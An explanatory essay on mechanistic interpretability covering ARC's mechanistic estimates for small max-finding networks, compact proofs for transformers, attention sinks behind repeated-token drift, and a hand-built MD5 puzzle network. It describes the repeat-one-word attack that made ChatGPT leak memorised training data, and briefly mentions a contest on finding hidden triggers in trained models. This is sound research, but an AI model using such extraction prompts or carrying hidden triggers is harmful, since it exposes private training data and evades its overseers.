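ARC treats this kind of calculation as the test of an explanation. It holds that explaining a trained network should lead to an estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from the weights rather than from running the network on examples. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Such an estimate can be poor. For a network that chooses among ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis.

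ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function of n yes-or-no inputs. If someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling would put the average output at 1. But if the only available explanation predicts an average of 0, a mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results are known and nothing in the explanation connects them to the untested inputs. If the function really does always output 1, ARC believes there will be a short explanation of why, which the mechanistic estimate can use.

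ARC judges an estimate by comparing it with random sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs would typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do as well with no more computation, on average over many networks, such as copies of the original with random noise added to the weights, because a single estimate might be close by luck. The estimate for the two-number network passes easily, since it takes a handful of operations and sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

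ARC has a second and stricter standard, which it calls surprise accounting. Every check that could have come out differently costs a number of bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the two-number network, ARC counts as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four outer pieces
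- about 22 bits for finding that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle pieces

The total is about 40 bits. ARC then adds any surprise about the accuracy that remains given the explanation, which is almost none here. An explanation amounts to full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training the network. ARC finds a match plausible because training probably had to tune the middle pieces until they were nearly equal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since the only firm limit ARC gives on the amount of selection is the number of bits the weights take up.

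Checking the pieces one at a time gives a proof that covers infinitely many inputs, but it works only for very small networks. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the list of checks soon takes far more bits than the weights.

### Ten numbers and 432 weights

ARC's next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to avoid checking every piece, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less confident than it was about the smaller one. The analysis also allowed the researchers to build a better version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

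The network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units reads ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC could explain only part of it. The clearest part is a pair of units that keeps track of the largest number so far. In ARC's numbering these are units 2 and 4, and they approximately follow the rules

new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, and their sum is the maximum so far. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the two units go from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). If another 5 comes next, unit 4 goes to zero, as it would for a 4, so this part of the network treats a repeat of the maximum like any smaller number.

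Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Units 6 and 1 do the same with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these "leave-one-out" maxima help to locate it. They can't do this on a tie, because leaving out one of two equal maxima changes nothing. ARC hand-built a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% of lists right, but it needs 22 hidden units. In the trained network, most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in the hand-built one. The approximations are also less accurate for more complex units.

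The running maximum starts from zero, so lists containing only negative numbers are a special case. Units 2 and 4 stay at zero throughout, and unit 7 gives the size of the latest number instead of comparing it with earlier ones. A list of ten −1s puts the units in this state but has no right answer, so ten different negative numbers would be a better test. Only 1 random list in 1,024 is entirely negative, so getting them all wrong would lower the network's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

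### One mechanism or two?

Two readers went further in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first found that a simple formula closely reproduced the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8, with an R² of 0.992 (a perfect fit would be 1). The formula combines the largest number so far with the second-largest so far, or with zero if the second-largest is negative. The weight on each depends on how many steps ago the largest appeared. This reader had not worked out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

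The second reader set all but the two largest numbers to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its ordinary errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. The change also made the network much easier to analyse, because each list was now just two events separated by some number of steps. But a list with eight numbers tied at exactly zero is an unusual input, and the network could work differently on ordinary lists. Also, in about 1% of random lists the second-largest number is negative, so the added zeros would be larger than it. The reader gave no details of how these lists were scored.

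With the simplified lists, the reader noticed that the network appeared to encode its answer in two ways, depending on which of the two numbers came first. Some units act as comparators. If the largest number comes first, a different set of comparators switches off for each gap between the two numbers. If the second-largest comes first, all the comparators switch off when the largest arrives.

Later calculations supported the idea that the order matters. If we know which units are on at each step, we can describe everything after the second number arrives with one linear formula. The reader calculated the spectral radius of each formula, which is roughly the largest factor by which the formula multiplies a pattern of activity without otherwise changing it. The values were between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second. The scores were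 also simpler when the largest number came second. A single pattern then accounted for 87–93% of their variation, whereas three patterns accounted for 94–98% when the largest number came first.

Other results from the same reader suggest a shared mechanism. In both orders, the hidden activity follows the same spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle it reaches into a position. The two orders differ by a correction about a quarter the size of the main spiral, which moves the answer from one number's position towards the other's. Reversing the order reverses the sign of the correction. The spiral and the correction use the same few dimensions of the hidden activity, and units seldom switched on or off as the reader varied the positions and sizes of the two numbers. Almost every ablation badly reduced accuracy, so the network seems to have few units to spare for a separate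 procedure.

The case for one mechanism seems stronger for the last stage, where the network turns its hidden activity into an answer. The evidence for two mechanisms comes from the earlier stage, and different linear formulas are weak evidence on their own. The reader found a separate formula for each of the 90 pairs of positions, but nobody would count these as 90 mechanisms. A patching experiment could test the one-mechanism account. If the correction distinguishes the two numbers, replacing it with the correction from the opposite order should make the network output the position of the largest number. Ablating each unit and scoring the two orders separately would also show whether any unit matters for only one of them.

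ARC responded by asking the reader to estimate the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with code that calculates the final hidden activity for two-number lists, but was unsure whether this was what ARC wanted. The code does not estimate accuracy on ordinary lists, in which all ten numbers are nonzero. *AlgZoo* sets that estimate as an open challenge, and ARC says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

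ARC's next advance was a method for MLPs (plain layered networks with no recurrence) with random weights, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) presented in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates each layer's approximate statistics from those of the layer before, without running the network. For example, a ReLU whose total input follows a standard bell curve outputs 0.40 on average, which can be calculated without drawing samples. The method also tracks how the units vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

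The method's advantage over random sampling was greatest for rare events, which matter most for finding unusual behaviour. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. That many random runs would probably not produce even one event that rare.

Training removes the randomness these results depend on. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method keeps only the simplest departures from a bell curve, while a trained network may depend on particular complicated ones. ARC organised a contest on such estimates with the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd. The contest starts with random networks, and its announcement calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

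### Why duplicate maxima don't trouble a transformer

A tie is a problem for the AlgZoo networks because they have to output a position. It matters much less when the task is to output the largest value. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of lists.

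The researchers found that the transformers all work in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.236, so a number gets exp(1.236), or about 3.44, times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. A number's position in the list hardly matters. The direct path also carries the last number in the list to the output, where it has a small effect.

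In the list 60, 60, 20, 5, the two 60s each get about half the attention. Both halves add to the score for "60", so the result is the same as with a single 60. Nearly 3.1% of all possible lists contain the maximum more than once, and the mechanism handles them without any special treatment.

A near-tie is harder. The shares of attention in 60, 59, 20, 5 are

60: 3.44 / (3.44 + 1) = 77%

59: 1 / (3.44 + 1) = 23%

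with practically nothing left for 20 and 5. In 60, 59, 59, 59 the single 60 gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53%, and the three 59s together get 47%. On average, copying a number raises its own score about 21.7 above the others. The lead of "60" over "59" is therefore roughly 12 points in the first list and 1.5 in the second. The direct path typically adds or subtracts about 2.5, so it could reverse the second result. A fourth 59 would be enough to outweigh the 60 on attention alone, but a list of four numbers has no room for it.

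These hard cases are rare. Of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, only 252 consist of one number and three copies of the number just below it. A random sample of 10,000 lists would miss all of them 86% of the time. A tester who tried only exact ties would miss them too, and would think the network had no difficulty with numbers of similar size.

In a constant list, such as four 37s, the head copies the same number however it divides its attention, so a wrong answer would have to come from the copying or the direct path. Gross and colleagues found that copying reliably favours the right number only for values above about 7. Smaller values seldom matter, because the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of lists. The 64 constant lists would test copying for every value, but not whether attention picks out the largest number.

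### Proofs that cover every list

Gross and colleagues could run each network on all 16.8 million possible lists, which gives its exact accuracy and counts as a proof. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and doesn't show how the network works. It also becomes impossible for longer lists, since there are more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten such numbers.

The researchers looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism. The first relies on how attention averages. For the list 60, 33, 12, 5, "59" beats "60" only if a certain sum is greater than zero, which follows from multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is always positive. Each number in the list contributes one term to the sum, and the direct path's effect is the same in every term because the last number is fixed. Replacing both 33 and 12 with whichever has the larger term cannot make the sum smaller.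 So if the network is right on 60, 33, 33, 5 and on 60, 12, 12, 5, it is also right on 60, 33, 12, 5. The proof handles the effect of position separately by assuming the least favourable order.

It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways of choosing the three values, and the proof has only a few cases for each. The network's structure guarantees that these lists, which contain repeated numbers, are the worst cases, though a tester relying on intuition might have dismissed them as oddities.

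Even shorter proofs do not require examining three values together. They rely on the claim that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and they replace whatever this explanation leaves out with the values that would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this replacement pessimal ablation. One version calculates the worst effect that any last number could have through the direct path, then uses that effect for every list.

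The proofs differ greatly in cost and in how much accuracy they guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three values | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

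The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The lower figures mean that the proof couldn't rule out mistakes on the remaining lists, not that the network makes more of them.

The last two rows differ because the two proofs handle worst cases differently. Suppose a margin is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. When that number is small, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is large, they are 10 and 0. The margin is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part gives 0. The better proof avoids this by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst case.

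Proofs of this kind also test the mechanistic claim. The guaranteed accuracy was higher where attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers, even among proofs of the same length. This test is stricter than measuring average faithfulness, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the claim leaves out. Even so, a guarantee of 70% leaves nearly a third of lists on which the proof does not show that the claimed mechanism is sufficient.

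Attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, each close to a very simple table. Gross and colleagues simplified the tables separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors don't add up.

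One alternative is to give up the guarantee and assume that such errors are unrelated to one another. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) does this for a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers from 1 to 64. The estimator tracks ten representative values for each quantity in the network and treats most of the quantities as independent. The average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer was estimated at 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. On copies of the network with noise added to the weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

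For simplicity, Wu considered only lists of ten different numbers. If the numbers were drawn independently, this would exclude about 52% of lists, and the remaining lists would be easier. Suppose attention fell by a factor of 3.44 for each decrease of 1 in the number, as in the networks of Gross and colleagues. The largest of ten different numbers would then always get at least 71% of the attention, but in an excluded list with one 60 and nine 59s, the 60 would get only 28%.

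## Language models given one word repeated many times

In the transformers that find the largest number, a head can divide its attention among four 37s in any way without changing the result. In large language models, the same property of attention leads to a failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. For some words, it did so for a while and then produced unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data.

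Nasr and colleagues measured the change in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that gives the probabilities of its outputs. After the model had repeated a word that it reads as a single token about 250 times, the probability that it would repeat the word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability was still above 99% after several thousand repeats. They couldn't explain the difference.

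Nasr and colleagues found a clue in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta that also drifts. As the repeats went on, the model's internal values for the repeated token came to resemble those for the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text. They suspected that the model was behaving as if a new document had begun, but they had only observed a resemblance and hadn't identified the components responsible.

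### Why the first token gets so much attention

In most language models, later tokens give much of their attention to the first token, even when that token carries no meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Attending to the first token is harmless because its value vector, the information that a head copies from a token, is very small. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, measured value vectors in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B for the tokens of a story. The first token's vector had a length of 0.46, compared with 2.6 to 4.8 for the next 14 tokens. Gu, Pang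 and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion parameters with a kind of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks formed.

To use the first token this way, a model has to mark it. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how LLaMA-2 does so:

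1. In the first attention layer, heads mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can't see what comes after it, so all its attention goes to itself. Its output is different enough that a single neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from the rest.
2. In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to this mark. They add very large values to the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer.
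3. Heads in later layers give high attention to the token with this unusually large hidden state.

### Why a run of one word looks like a single word

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If every token so far is the same word, they all have the same value vector v, and the output is

w₁v + w₂v + … + wₙv = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)v = v

whatever the weights are. Suppose v is (2, −1) and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first number of the output is 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2 and the second is −0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −1. Equal weights give the same result.

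Position information doesn't make the copies distinguishable. LLaMA-2, like most recent models, uses rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that determine the attention scores. This changes the weights but not v, so the hundredth copy of a word gets the same output as the first. Gu and colleagues proved that the copies also stay identical through every later layer, since each layer receives identical inputs, so if the model marks the first copy, it also marks the rest.

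The same argument could explain why words of two tokens are safe. The two tokens have different value vectors, so the average is a mixture that matches neither. (Only OpenAI can check this inside gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.)

Real prompts usually have some other text before the repeated word. If this prefix receives a share p of the attention, and the average of its value vectors is u, the output is pu + (1 − p)v. It differs from v by p(u − v), so the difference disappears as p shrinks. As the run gets longer, p must shrink, because softmax limits each token's share to exp(δ)/n, where δ is the largest possible gap between scores. For a prefix of k tokens and value vectors no longer than r, Yona and colleagues showed that after n repeats the difference is at most

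2rk × exp(δ) / n

They extended this to a theorem about whole transformers. As the number of repeats grows without limit, the model's representation of the last repeated token converges to its representation of the same word on its own. The theorem assumes that the prefix has a fixed length, that position affects only the attention scores, and only by a limited amount, and that a small change in a layer's input causes only a limited change in its output. The published proof moves from each layer to the next as if only the last token mattered. The early repeats matter too and haven't converged, but their share of the attention also shrinks towards zero, so the conclusion holds.

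The theorem does not predict trouble after only a few hundred repeats. With a prefix of five tokens and a gap of 5.69, the average that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, the limit on the prefix's share of attention stays above 100% until about 1,480 repeats. Yona and colleagues therefore measured the convergence in LLaMA-2. They ran the model on "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", first with each word alone and then with up to 500 repeats after a short prefix. The first attention layer's outputs for the two inputs moved clearly closer together within the 500 repeats.

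### What ablation added

Yona and colleagues then followed the repeated tokens into the later layers. As the number of repeats grew, the hidden state became larger, until its norm (its overall size) was similar to that of the beginning-of-sequence token. Later layers gave the repeated tokens about as much attention as they normally give the first token. Four models showed the pattern, although the number of repeats needed to create a sink varied widely:

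| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

The evidence so far was still a resemblance, though a more detailed one than Nasr and colleagues had, and other neurons could have been producing the large norms in the repeated tokens. To test this, Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 inputs with 1,200 repeats of "Another", "one", "bit", "es", "the" and "dust", and set the sink neurons to zero. The norms fell sharply for both the repeated tokens and the beginning-of-sequence token. Ablation had similar effects in the other three models.

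This shows that the same neurons produce both sets of large norms, but not that the large norms cause the drift into unrelated text, because the experiment measured hidden states and not what the model wrote. Zeroing the neurons also removes the normal sink on the first token, and models need that sink to write fluently.

Yona and colleagues designed a correction that is a better test of the cause. It leaves the first token alone and records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low. It then uses that value for every later token, so no new sink can form. If the run of repeated words had nothing before it, the second token would carry the mark too, and the correction would copy the wrong value. The published before-and-after evidence consists of two examples from LLaMA-1. In one, the uncorrected model drifted from repeating "poem" to writing about the United States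 in the 19th century. The correction prevented this kind of drift, but two examples are too few to tell how often it works.

The correction has little effect on performance on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully, and hardly changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five, which suggests a small but real loss in performance, although Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible.

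### A new mechanism or an old one in the wrong place?

The results favour the second explanation. Of the three readings of an odd result, they come closest to a single mechanism operating outside the conditions in which it works. In LLaMA-2, the neurons that respond to repeated words are the same ones that respond to the first token of any text, so the model doesn't need a special procedure for them.

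However, a long run of one repeated word switches the mechanism the model uses for an individual token. The model normally processes the five-hundredth token as "not first", but in a long run it processes that token as "first". Every ordinary text involves both mechanisms, but normally the model processes only one position as "first".

The first attention layer might detect position 1, or it might detect any token whose attention output contains only its own value vector. Ordinary text can't distinguish these possibilities, because only the first token meets either condition. A run of one word with nothing before it can distinguish them, because every token then meets the second condition but only the first token is at position 1.

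Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. With random tokens as input, 75% of the heads in Mistral 7B still had one, as did about 90% in two LLaMA models, so strange text alone doesn't separate the two descriptions. With a single token repeated 64 times, no heads had one. That zero is misleading because the model was marking every token, and if the tokens shared the attention equally, the first would average only about 7%.

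Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the second description on ordinary text instead of a repeated word, by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2, from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, and from 4% to 15% in a newer version of Mistral 7B. Changing the position code of the first token made little difference.

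The researchers also put one different word into a run of identical ones. When the different word came third in Llama-3.2-3B, the two copies before it had very large activations and the copies after it didn't, as the averaging argument predicts. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently. The effect was weaker in Mistral and in pythia-1b, where it also depended on which words they used.

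Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, so the mark comes from early layers. But forcing it in the first layer alone had little effect in Llama 2. This complicates the account of that model, because it suggests that marking there takes more than the first attention layer.

A further weakness is that Yona and colleagues reported on only a few words, although LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens is small enough to test a long run of every one. Runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" did not create sinks. The theorem implies only that a long run will come to resemble a single copy of the same word, so either these runs were too short or LLaMA-2 doesn't strongly mark these words even when they come first. Running the model on each word alone would help to settle this. Yona and colleagues also found that some sequences without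 exact repetition can create sinks.

The step from misplaced sinks to unrelated text is the least certain. Yona and colleagues say it's unclear why the drift sometimes leads to memorised training data. They also found that Pythia-12b began to describe 3D printing after only 50 repeats of "as", whereas Kiya and colleagues found the weakest effect of repetition in its smaller relative, pythia-1b. The large difference in size between the models might explain this, but sinks may not be the only cause of the drift.

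### Does the account hold for newer models?

Later work supports the first stage, in which averaging sets the first token apart. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the word "sink" repeated many times, and the value vectors at all 15 positions had a length of about 0.46, the same as for an ordinary first token. BLOOM, an older open model that encodes position differently, showed the same pattern. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues also traced sinks to the averaging of value vectors. They created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens could attend to which.

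GPT-2 is one of two exceptions that each break an assumption of the averaging argument. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so copies of a word have different value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that 62% of heads in GPT2-XL still had an attention sink on the first token when the input was one token repeated many times. When they swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the sink moved to the fifth.

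The other exception is GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, which adds a learned term to the bottom of the softmax formula. The weights on the actual tokens then add up to less than 1. If each of t identical tokens has a score s and the extra term is exp(b), the output is

v × t × exp(s) / (t × exp(s) + exp(b))

When s equals b, the first copy outputs 1/2 of v, the second 2/3 and the tenth 10/11, so the first copy is again different from the rest. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS kept its sink when they gave it repeated tokens.

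Researchers agree less about the second stage, in which the hidden state becomes very large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the large values emerge abruptly in one layer, while *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a small number of early layers that amplify one direction in the hidden state. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single input channel controls them, and that an explanation from earlier in 2026 works for only a few models. Findings about the particular neurons in LLaMA-2 therefore generalize poorly to other models. Some newer designs may not need sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes gates that let a head output nothing when its output would not be useful.

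The strongest current models still make errors with repetition, but the errors look different. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, tested several on copying strings of letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but with long runs of one letter they often stopped too early or continued far too long. Copying a run correctly depends on how many copies the model has already written, and identical value vectors don't contain that information.

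Guo and colleagues proved that the problem can be unavoidable for some simpler transformers. Computers round numbers, so after enough identical tokens, adding another doesn't change the model's output. A model that correctly writes the last letter of a long run will then write another, because its output is the same whether one letter remains or none. The proof doesn't cover models with rotary position embedding, although small models of this kind also failed in the researchers' experiments.

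This failure can also occur without misplaced sinks. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), three leading models copied less accurately when a text contained more exact repeats of a block of four to ten tokens. The argument about identical tokens doesn't apply directly here, because each block contains different value vectors. The models more likely lose their place among similar passages. Counting can fail for another reason. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that a model can output the wrong number of repeated words even when its internal values contain the right one.

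Guo and colleagues also trained small models in which position changes the value vectors. These models copied runs of a single letter perfectly at every length tested within the training range. They were nearly perfect on longer strings, up to about 5,005 tokens, the limit of their position code.

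## Puzzle networks whose builders knew the answer

The builder of a puzzle network knows what it is meant to compute and can tell a solver, at least up to a point, whether an explanation is right. Yona and colleagues could not check their explanation of the sink neurons in LLaMA-2 this way, because nobody designed those neurons.

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle of this kind. Solvers got a complete network, including its weights, that reads a short text and outputs 0 for nearly every input. They had to find out what the network does, given only one example input, "vegetable dog", which outputs 0.

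### A network built around a tie

A student called Alex began with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. Every weight was a whole number, so someone had clearly set the weights by hand. Alex worked out that these layers compare 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 fixed targets. For a byte v and its target x, the network calculates

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

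| v − x | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

For any difference d of 1 or more, the three terms cancel, because (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. The result is therefore 1 when v and x tie and 0 for every other pair of whole numbers. With fractions the test would be less strict, since a difference of 0.5 gives 0.5. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, describes a computer check of the formula for every target from 1 to 254. The algebra also covers the boundary values 0 and 255, which the check left out.

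The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15. If all the bytes match, the total is 1. If 15 match, it is 0. If fewer match, it is negative, and a final ReLU would turn it into 0. So the network outputs 1 only when all 16 comparisons are ties.

Ties practically never occurred in ARC's networks and had no right answer, but this network was built to detect one. If the 16 bytes are effectively random, they all match about once in 3 × 10³⁸ inputs. A tester could try a billion random strings, get 0 every time and reasonably conclude that the network always outputs 0. But reading the weights of two of its 2,721 layers is enough to see that there may be an exception.

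Searching for the exception by small improvements doesn't work either. The equality test is flat except within 1 of the target, so its output doesn't show which way to change a wrong byte. Jane Street had deliberately ruled out using such standard methods to work backwards from the output.

### Matching the network to MD5

Alex still had to find out what the other layers calculate. He first converted the network into a huge set of equations for a solver program. He then cut the number of units from about 2 million to 75,000 by merging those that only passed a value along, but the solver never finished. A different kind of solver got the problem down to 20,000 variables and then stalled.

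He began to suspect a hash function, a procedure that turns a text into a scrambled number of fixed length and is meant to be very hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which matched ChatGPT's answer to him that most common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This was only a rough clue, since the network turned out to use the hash function MD5, which has 64 steps in its official description, *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992).

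The real evidence came when Alex gave the network chosen text and compared the values in its second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same text, calculated with separate programs. Only the MD5 hash matched.

An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so an unrelated function would almost never match it by chance. Even a single match is overwhelming evidence that the network computes MD5 on that text. But a network that computes MD5 only on short inputs would give the same hashes for short texts as one that computes it on every input, so no number of short matches could distinguish the two. Alex knew he hadn't proved that the network worked on every input, and he later noticed that it gave the wrong hash for longer texts.

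### The length fault

MD5 processes text in 64-byte blocks. According to Rivest, the last eight bytes of the final block hold the text's length in bits, and at least one bit of padding must come before them. That leaves room for 55 whole characters in a single block, which is the size of the network's input.

MD5 stores the length with its lowest byte first. A byte can't hold more than 255, so a length of 256 bits or more has to carry into the next byte, just as 9 + 1 carries into the tens column. The network's first seven layers calculate the length but leave out the carry:

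| Characters | Bits | Length bytes in MD5 | Length bytes in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 104 | 104 0 0 0 | 104 0 0 0 |
| 31 | 248 | 248 0 0 0 | 248 0 0 0 |
| 32 | 256 | 0 1 0 0 | 256 0 0 0 |
| 48 | 384 | 128 1 0 0 | 384 0 0 0 |

The row for 32 characters is an inference. Jane Street describes the fault as affecting inputs longer than 32 characters in one place and inputs of 256 bits or more in another. Since 32 characters are 256 bits, the two descriptions conflict at exactly that length. The second is more likely, because a missing carry would already cause errors at 256 bits. Boundary-value testing would include inputs of 31, 32 and 33 characters, and the 32-character input alone would show which description is correct.

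The network then converts each length byte into eight bits. It turns 384 into 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with the lowest bit first. These still add up correctly (130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384), but 130 is not a bit, and the later layers work properly only with zeros and ones. The same layers do the same arithmetic for long texts as for short ones, though they weren't built for a number this large.

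MD5 uses these four length bytes in only four of its 64 steps, the 15th, 26th, 36th and 51st. The first 14 steps should therefore be correct even for a long text. Each step builds on the one before, so the error spreads from the 15th step through the rest of the calculation.

To locate the fault, Alex had Google's Gemini write a correct version of MD5 and matched the network's units to the variables in that code. He then followed long inputs through the network until its values differed from the correct ones. There were only 55 possible lengths, so he could examine them all. He learned enough to describe a modified MD5 that goes wrong in the same way as the network. This evidence supports a mechanistic claim much better than matching hashes does, because it compares the intermediate steps and covers the lengths at which the simpler claim, that the network computes standard MD5, fails.

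How easily a tester finds the fault depends on how they choose inputs. The fault affects 24 of the 55 lengths, so a randomly chosen length has a 44% chance of triggering it. A string drawn at random from all those of up to 55 characters would almost always trigger it, because nearly all of those strings are long. But people tend to type short phrases. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports testing the whole network on five phrases, the longest with 17 characters. It concludes that the network implements MD5 and doesn't mention the fault.

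Alex hoped the fault might be a way to reverse the hash. After two days on it, he wrote to Jane Street and learned that the builders hadn't intended the fault. The hidden text was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. It has 13 characters, well short of the lengths at which the network goes wrong. The builders had chosen two ordinary words so that solvers could find them by hashing pairs of words until a pair matched. Alex had already tried this with the 10,000 most common words, and he succeeded with a longer list.

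The boundary value had exposed a real difference between the network and MD5. The difference was irrelevant to finding the hidden text, but it mattered for the claim about mechanism. Before Alex wrote, the builders would presumably have confirmed that the network computes MD5, because that was what they had meant to build, but the claim is false for 24 lengths.

Builders can be more mistaken about trained networks. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a later contest in which solvers looked for inputs that triggered hidden behaviour in trained models. In the warm-up puzzle, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. After the contest, Jane Street reported that general mentions of "pi" often worked too.

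### An image classifier with two ways to reach one label

Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) reviews two earlier puzzles that also used trained networks. Casper wrote the programs that labelled the training examples, but training set the weights. He thought researchers too often chose problems that suited their methods, so he wanted to give them problems they hadn't picked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles, the second with some reservations. Bau Lab now publishes similar puzzles monthly as *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

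The first network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. To label a picture, Casper compared it with one reference picture, a handwritten 1, and added up the difference in brightness at each pixel. Pictures with a small or a large total got label 1, and those in between got label 0.

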